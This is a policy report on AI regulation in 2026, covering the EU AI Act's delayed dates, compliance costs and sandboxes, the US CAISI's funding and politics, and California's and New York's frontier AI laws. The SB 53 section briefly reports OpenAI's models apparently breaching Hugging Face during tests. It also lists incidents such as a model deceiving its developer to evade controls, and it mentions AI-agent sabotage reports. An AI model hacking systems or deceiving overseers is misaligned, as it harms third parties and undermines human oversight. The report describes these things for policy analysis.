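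Lack of readiness was among the official reasons for changing the date. In the recitals of *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explain the law's purpose, the European Parliament and Council of the EU cite the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" and the late arrival of technical standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into methods that engineers can follow. They conclude that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. A Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

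The lack of standards is a good reason for delay, because without them a small firm has to pay a lawyer to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. The lack of authorities is a weaker reason, because governments caused that problem themselves by missing a deadline, and the delay reduced the pressure on those that were late. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that appoints no authority, but these are slow. The new dates are at least fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not every state is ready.

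The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. This exemption could protect a simple scoring tool for years, but it is less useful for software that its developer regularly rebuilds.

National authorities are needed for some enforcement before 2027. Chatbots must already disclose that they are machines, and Verdict, a business and technology news site, reports that a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent was due to apply from 2 December 2026. The AI Office is responsible if a very large online platform offers such a tool, but a national authority normally handles the case if a small company sells it as a separate app. A state without such an authority has to rely on criminal law or other regulators.

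### What compliance costs a small firm

The Commission published its main cost estimates with the original proposal in 2021. For a high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected the technical requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is at most about 8.5% of the system's value.

For many young firms, the larger cost would be a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls design, testing and repairs. A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Most of this cost is fixed. A medical device maker usually has such a system already and can extend it, whereas a software start-up may have to build one from scratch.

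In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of EU technology rules, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller also warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. CEPS replied that Mueller had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI spending in general, although it had estimated in its study that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. It added that many firms already did some of what the Act would require.

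The reply is convincing about the €31 billion but less so about the €400,000, which could be realistic for a firm with no procedures in place. Both sides also based their estimates on a draft whose requirements lawmakers have since changed, and the actual costs will become clear only once firms have to comply.

### Reliefs for smaller firms

The Act makes several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which broadly means firms with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million. The 2026 amendments extended some of these concessions to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million.

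| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to sandboxes | National and EU-level | EU-level only |
| Technical documentation | Simplified form | Simplified form |
| Quality management system | Simplified version of some parts, if the firm has no partner or linked companies | Scaled to the firm's size, with no simplified version |
| Lower maximum fines | All breaches | All except prohibited practices |

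The simplified quality management system is probably the most valuable of these, because it reduces the largest fixed cost. Before 2026, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use it. The savings depend on guidelines the Commission still has to write. The simplified documentation form is more certain to help, since certification bodies must accept it.

For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. An SME with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000 over a high-risk system, but up to €15 million if it supplies a general-purpose model.

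Because of the exception for prohibited practices, a firm's maximum fine can rise sharply when it outgrows SME status. The maximum for these practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover, so an SME with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of up to €3.5 million. If it grows slightly and becomes a small mid-cap, its maximum rises tenfold to €35 million. The full amount is unlikely because authorities must consider a smaller firm's economic viability when they set a fine.

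### Inside a sandbox

Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act first required. Several states can share one. The AI Office may also open its own for the systems it supervises. Spain started early and selected 12 AI systems for a pilot in 2025.

The Lyon company with the recruitment software would first apply to the French authority. Under Article 58, an applicant should get a decision within three months, and SMEs normally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the tests, the time limit and the safeguards. The plan also covers any trial of the software on real job applications.

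The authority has to explain what the law expects and help the company identify risks, such as bias against older applicants. Someone must also choose suitable tests, build a secure place to run them and interpret the results. Because job applications contain personal data, the data protection authority must take part too. A general checklist is of limited use because acceptable performance depends on what the system is for. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, give the example of a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy, which may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for a car that has to avoid pedestrians.

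Landa-Oregi and colleagues report that national authorities have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. They base this on their work with industry partners rather than a survey of authorities, and they are developing a tool for such assessments. Still, their description fits the fact that most authorities received this job only recently.

At the end of its time in the sandbox, the company receives an exit report on the tests and their results, and it can ask for written proof of what it completed. Market surveillance authorities and certification bodies must take these documents into account favourably, which should shorten later checks. But the company must still carry out the normal conformity assessment. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* contrasts sandbox participation with following the official standards, which earns a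 legal presumption that the system complies. Once the standards are available, some firms may see little reason to enter a sandbox.

A company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for those laws took part and gave guidance. The company remains liable for any harm to other people, and the authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Before December 2027 most participants gain little from the protection, because there are no fines yet for breaking the high-risk rules.

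Firms may also stay away because in a sandbox they reveal their product's weaknesses to a regulator that may later investigate them, and the Act does not let the regulator relax the rules in return. Timing may also deter them. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes three months to answer an application, the company has one month left before the rules for its software begin.

### Did financial sandboxes help firms raise money?

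The idea of a regulatory sandbox comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one for financial-technology firms in 2016, and regulators in many countries copied it. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied whether the British scheme helped participants attract investment. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare funding changes after entry with those at firms that had not entered. Participants raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half.

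The main difficulty in estimating the sandbox's effect on fundraising is selection. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications in its first two rounds, and it looked for real innovation, a benefit to consumers and readiness to test. Investors look for similar qualities, so many of the successful applicants might have raised more money anyway. Comparing them with firms that entered later reduces this problem, because the FCA eventually chose those firms too. The problem remains to some extent because a firm may apply just when its product is ready and it is about to seek investment.

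Some of the extra money may also have come at the expense of firms outside the sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* cites evidence that fintech investment tends to rise when a country introduces a sandbox, which would suggest a wider benefit. But governments are more likely to open one where the industry is already growing. The article also reports mixed findings from policymakers on whether sandboxes increased competition.

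The effect could well be smaller for AI. A financial firm often needs a licence before it can trade, and a sandbox can help it get one. The AI Act requires no licence, so there is less delay to remove. Investors also knew that a firm admitted to the FCA's scheme had been picked by a regulator from many applicants. Under the AI Act, authorities should offer broad access and keep up with demand, which is fairer to small firms but makes admission a weaker signal of quality.

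### The same few specialists

To guide the Lyon company, an authority needs someone who can judge whether a test for bias is sound and someone who can relate the result to the Act. It needs the same two people to investigate a complaint about a rival's recruitment software. If each sandbox project occupied two specialists for six months, 20 projects a year would take up 20 of the 100 posts in the German draft, which must also cover a help desk for companies. In a small state, a single project could occupy all of the authority's AI specialists.

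It is hard to settle by law whether authorities should put sandboxes or enforcement first. Authorities must keep up with demand for sandbox places, which draws staff towards firms that volunteer for supervision, although the worst breaches are more likely among firms that avoid it. An official who has spent months advising a company may also be reluctant to find fault with it later. Separate teams for advice and enforcement would prevent this, but they would require more staff, who are already scarce.

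Sandbox work still helps enforcement to some extent, because officials who test real products learn what to look for in others. This experience is most useful to gain before the high-risk rules begin, when there are fewer breaches to investigate. A state that opens its sandbox early in 2027 could spend most of the year training its staff, but the new deadline allows it to wait until four months before the first of those rules apply.

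States could also share a sandbox, so that the smallest ones would not each have to build a test environment. Sharing would reduce the risk that firms seek out the most lenient authority, a concern that Landa-Oregi and colleagues trace to the European Parliament. For firms that only need a legal question answered, an advice service is cheaper. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* cites World Bank research which found that such services can reach far more small firms than a sandbox can, and sooner.

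## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest American counterpart to the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from a developer, test its model and impose a fine. CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and the developer does not have to act on the results. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It continued under the next president with a new name and mission statement, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

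The centre's name changed again in 2026. President Donald Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By early November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI is still the more familiar name, and most 2026 budgets and bills use it.

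### What the centre does

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers to test their models and give them feedback. The tests cover dangers such as cyberattacks and the use of models to develop chemical or biological weapons. The centre also evaluates foreign models, particularly Chinese ones, and supports voluntary standards for testing and security. In theory, it also coordinates federal agencies' work on AI risks. It is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

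No statute sets out these tasks, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have to listen to the centre. An enforcement case needs several steps, from the first signal to a defence in court, and CAISI carries out only the testing. Even testing is difficult when the system is an AI agent. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers need much more time to examine an agent's every step than to score its final answer.

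Publishing its results is the centre's main way of putting pressure on a developer.

### What it costs and what it might get

Several figures for CAISI's budget are in circulation, and only the first two in this table are money it has received.

| Amount | Source | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | Appropriations for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | Received |
| $10 million in total | Technology Modernization Fund loan, spread over two years | Adds about $5 million a year |
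| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | Awaiting Congress |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee only |
| $100 million a year | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what the centre needs | Included in a draft bill |

The first two amounts gave CAISI about $15 million in 2026. The loan comes from a federal fund for modernising agencies' technology and does not raise the regular budget. Congress also set the appropriation as a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI less and still followed the instructions. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes instructions to spend "no less than" $55 million on NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million on CAISI.

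NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts and $16 million on top of an existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Most of the scientists and engineers would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and communications. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST officials, puts the requested total at $28 million. The extra $1 million is probably an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme, which is exactly that amount.

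The request comes to about $470,000 per new post, including equipment and outside help. At that rate, $100 million would support about 210 posts. Higher pay in industry would still make hiring hard, as it does for the AI Office. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, proposed recruiting evaluation experts for temporary "tours of duty" at a House hearing in July. That would widen the pool of candidates, but some would later return to the companies whose models they had tested.

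The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but Congress does not appear to have agreed a final figure for CAISI by early December. House appropriators proposed $725 million for all NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate committee made its own proposal in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and the two houses must settle their differences. In November the Associated Press still gave the centre's annual allocation as $10 million.

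### Writing the centre into law

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but the centre would receive none of it until Congress also passed an appropriation.

Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because a House rule barred the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by appropriators. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported a higher figure but did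 not want to endanger the bill over it, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment. The obstacle to more money in June was therefore mostly procedural.

The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries up to that of the vice president. Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that cap. The director would take part in interagency White House meetings on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council, which would make it harder for other officials to leave the centre out of a decision.

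The draft gives the centre no power to make or enforce rules, and its agreements with developers stay voluntary. No federal, state or local authority could use information that a developer gave the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. The reason is that companies will share more if they do not expect the information to be used against them. But if a developer handed over records of a dangerous flaw, a regulator might have to establish the same facts from another source before it could act. The draft leaves unclear whether the centre's own test results count as information from the developer, and a company's lawyers would probably argue that they do.

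Only organisations with a "demonstrated ability" to develop or evaluate frontier systems could make agreements with the centre. This would spare most small firms the work of taking part. It could also exclude a new testing group that has good methods but no track record.

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have reached a full House vote by early December. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a larger version of the plan, authorising $100 million a year, in a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act*. That draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also override many state AI laws. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill it described includes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, so it is probably based on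 the joint draft. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must start again under Democratic majorities. The unanimous committee vote suggests that the centre itself would keep support in both parties.

### Two directors and an end to publication

In 2026, the executive branch changed the centre's leadership, publications and reporting line without needing approval from Congress. In April, the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company.

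Chris Fall took over but resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. A resignation is weaker evidence of interference than a removal, because directors resign for many reasons. Fall's resignation still left the centre without a permanent head, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman therefore runs both CAISI and NIST, which has about 2,700 posts.

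The centre also became less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Withholding a report can be justified, for example if it describes an unrepaired security flaw, but such reasons do not apply to every assessment. The administration's own budget request had promised at least four published reports a year.

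Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

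Both effects are possible, and the second could make the first worse. A centre that gains influence through access to the president has more to lose by reporting something the president does not want to hear. No public evidence so far shows that anyone altered a test result, but the centre no longer publishes reports, which are one of the few ways outsiders could detect such a change.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

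### The export controls of June 2026

While the centre was losing influence, the government showed that it could restrict a model without the centre's involvement. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

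Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Both returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

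Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad, or shares controlled technology with foreigners in the United States. Congress did not design them to judge whether a model is safe, but they can be powerful against an online model, which has users in many countries. A developer that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign may have to switch the model off for everyone.

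CAISI had only a small part in these decisions. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, appears to have had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

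The US imposed its controls within days of the tests, without the waiting period for a reply that the EU's AI Act requires before a fine. That speed would be valuable if a model posed an immediate danger. But because CAISI stopped publishing assessments that same month, outsiders could not check whether the models were dangerous enough to block, or whether they were any safer when they returned.

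### Why some call it licensing

A licence is permission to sell, and the executive order says that developers do not need one. The argument that the system is licensing in practice depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to cooperate. Suppose a company earns $20 million a day from a model. Going offline for 19 days, as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable, would cost it $380 million. If refusing early access raised the chance of a similar order by ten percentage points, refusal would cost $38 million on average, and the company would grant access unless doing so cost more. The daily revenue and the ten-point increase are invented, but a large enough threat can make a voluntary request hard to refuse.

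The comparison with licensing is weaker in other respects. The government has restricted only a few models from two companies, and most developers have released theirs without asking for approval. An ordinary licensing law would also set public criteria, deadlines and a route of appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November. The present system is perhaps best described as an informal veto over the most capable models.

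For smaller firms, an informal veto may be worse than a published rule. The business leaders in the June discussions had access to the White House, which a young developer usually lacks. Such a firm would also struggle to plan a launch around criteria it cannot read. Small firms that build on other companies' models face a more immediate risk, because a product that depended on Fable could have stopped working for almost three weeks.

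In September, Trump added another voluntary arrangement, in which leading companies agreed to standards that include working with independent auditors. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, questioned what role government testing has if companies also choose their own evaluators. One answer is that a public tester does not depend on the company for income. CAISI has that independence, but it still needs the company's permission to test.

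### Bills that would join expertise to power

Several proposals in Congress would give the government legal power to act on technical findings, though they differ on who should do the testing. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents, assess safety and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power, designed for AI, would replace the improvised use of export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

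The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking. Developers would have to provide a model and details of its training and safety tests before release. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

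That last provision protects developers from endless delay, but it would also let models through if the agency had too few testers to finish in time. The NSA has long experience of cyberattacks and more people with security clearances than CAISI, but CAISI already has specialists in evaluating AI. Senator Mark Warner has instead proposed a NIST-led testing process that would build on the institute's existing staff.

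### Should the centre leave NIST?

The Great American AI Act draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would also license private auditors. H.R. 9363 would keep it in NIST and let the commerce secretary study a transfer. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving it to a different department.

Those who favour moving the centre out of the Commerce Department argue that the department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding a profitable model unsafe. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The State Department knows more about diplomacy, and the War Department knows more about military uses. Leaving NIST could also give the centre a full-time head who is closer to the officials who make decisions.

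One argument for keeping CAISI in NIST is that it can draw on the institute's measurement specialists and avoid paying for its own administration. NIST's AI programme had 93 posts and $56 million in 2026, and CAISI accounted for only about a fifth of that money. Developers may also share more with a standards body than with an agency that can punish them. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the centre has the right focus but lacks capacity. A reorganisation would not add capacity by itself, and it could take months of senior staff time in an office this small.

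NIST is a sensible place for the centre while testing remains voluntary, because voluntary testing depends heavily on developers' trust. If Congress makes testing compulsory, the centre will need that trust less and will need lawyers, investigators and a clear channel of communication with whoever can stop a release. A separate agency would then make more sense.

Neither location would protect the centre from the kind of pressure it faced in 2026. The White House removed a director who worked several levels below the president, and it could remove the head of a new agency just as easily unless the law limited its power to do so. The June draft of H.R. 9363 gives the director no fixed term and lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations. A duty to publish each evaluation by a set date, with an exception for unrepaired security flaws, would cost little and could apply in any department.

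## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

CAISI can test a developer's model only with the developer's consent, but California and New York have passed laws that bind the same companies. California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks and to report certain incidents, but neither requires a model to pass a test before release.

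Both laws began as stronger bills. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 was the compromise. According to California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers weakened it further in September 2025 by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting more companies from the main duties. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

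### Which duties reach which firms

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The company that trains it is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer owned by a group above that threshold counts as large even if its own revenue is small.

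New York now uses the same thresholds. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the law exempts some academic research and covers models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered.

Suppose a ten-person start-up with $2 million in revenue looks for faults in other companies' models. A mid-sized developer earns $200 million and has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer earns $10 billion and has trained several larger models.

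| Duty | Start-up | Mid-sized developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at each release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for staff who report dangers (California) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
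| Registration and fees (New York) | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties set by these laws | No | No | Yes |

The start-up seems to be exempt even if it fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself uses or intends to use. The law also helps firms that evaluate models. A developer that shares an unreleased model mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it, so it does not have to publish a transparency report first. The start-up might eventually benefit from CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 requires the state to plan.

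A mid-sized developer's basic report needs only a website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer that already publishes a model card, the usual document describing a new model, can include all this in it. The duty to report incidents matters more for safety, but SB 53 sets no fine for a developer of this size that fails to report one. The developer's safety staff can sue, though, if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

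A frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and controls the models it runs internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law sets no standard for what a framework must promise. The state enforces commitments that the company wrote itself, so a company faces less risk of enforcement if its commitments are vague.

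### What counts as an incident

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Under either law, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most large developers operate in both states, so from January they will in practice follow New York's deadline.

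The definition of an incident is narrow. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

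A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property.

The first three categories do not fit the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The fourth might fit, but OpenAI could argue that its models attacked another company and did not deceive OpenAI. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the breach. New York's amended law uses much the same categories, so it probably would not have covered the breach either.

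Other parts of SB 53 could still apply. A developer's framework must cover risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. California could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework during the tests. The EU's AI Act is less clear about models that are still in testing.

### California divides the work

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Cal OES may forward incident reports to the attorney general but does not have to. Safety staff who see a breach can report it to the attorney general directly, but if they do not, and Cal OES fails to notice that a report indicates a breach, the attorney general might never learn of it.

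SB 53 gives neither office the power to demand internal documents or test a model, so an investigation would have to rely on whatever general powers the attorney general already has. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, view the law more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies, which hold much of the expertise, manage the risks. Their approach still requires the state to verify what companies tell it, which takes technical staff.

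The legislature expected Cal OES to need low millions of dollars a year, and the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, to need hundreds of thousands. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, estimated that it would need eight staff and $2 million a year and could not take on the work without new funding. Those figures seem to come from an earlier draft under which incident reports went to the attorney general, so the department probably needs fewer people under the final law.

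It is unclear how many people California has assigned to SB 53 since then. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed 1,914 posts for Cal OES and 6,093 for the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), but nearly all are for other work. The clearest additions are two advisers whom the California Council on Science and Technology placed temporarily in June 2026, one at Cal OES and one at the Department of Technology (CCST, 2026). Michael Chen, the adviser at Cal OES, previously worked at METR and helped review a developer's report on sabotage by AI agents. He is well qualified to judge an incident report, but one adviser cannot also check every framework and quarterly summary.

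As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have published a count of incident reports or brought a case under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. A low total could mean that developers had few accidents, that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of them, or that companies failed to report them.

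### New York builds an office

In New York, the reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT also registers large developers and can write rules to implement the act. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards. According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT also enforces some provisions itself, while the attorney general can sue over others.

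DIGIT was still small in the autumn. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was its first full-time hire. More hires were due in the coming weeks and months, and department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit for AI enforcement. Developers do not have to file incident reports under the act until January, so New York has had nothing to enforce yet.

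The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the centre's funding at $55 million in donations and capital. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's regular appropriation. Some of the money may go on buildings and equipment, and if AI companies or their investors are among the donors, the centre will need rules to keep them from influencing its findings. But the centre could give New York engineers who can tell whether a framework is sound, and California has no similar arrangement.

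Large developers will pay at least part of the department's costs of administering the disclosure rules, each through a pro rata (proportional) assessment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The basis for the shares is unclear. Suppose the costs are $5 million a year and five companies pay, one with revenue of $600 million and the others with $100 billion between them. Equal shares would cost the smallest company $1 million, or 0.17% of its revenue, while shares based on revenue would cost it about $30,000. Revenue-based shares are fairer to a company that has just crossed the threshold, but they make DIGIT more dependent on the few largest payers.

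### Fines that a large company can afford

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies that fail to file a disclosure statement, or file a false one, also risk a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing.

If the frontier developer saves $50 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework, a single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if punishment were certain. For the fines to exceed the savings, California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations, and New York would have to prove 18. The EU could fine a company of this size up to $300 million.

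The fines could still have some effect by damaging a company's reputation, but only if someone discovers the breach. Business groups, by contrast, argued that the $1 million maximum was excessive for a paperwork error. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by tying each penalty to the severity of the violation and excusing reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What the thresholds do to competition

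The thresholds spare small firms most of the fixed costs. If a framework, its assessments and the quarterly summaries cost $2 million a year, they would take all of the ten-person start-up's revenue but only 0.02% of the frontier developer's. Europe's data protection law applies to companies of every size, so it provides better evidence of what happens without such thresholds.

A threshold can also discourage growth, because a company that crosses it takes on all the extra duties at once. With a profit margin of 10%, a developer would need another $20 million in sales to cover the $2 million cost of those duties, so crossing the threshold would leave it worse off only if its revenue stopped between $500 million and $520 million. Few fast-growing AI companies would turn away customers for that reason. At the earlier draft's $100 million threshold, the same duties would have cost 2% of revenue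 instead of 0.4%, so raising the threshold reduced both the disincentive and the law's reach.

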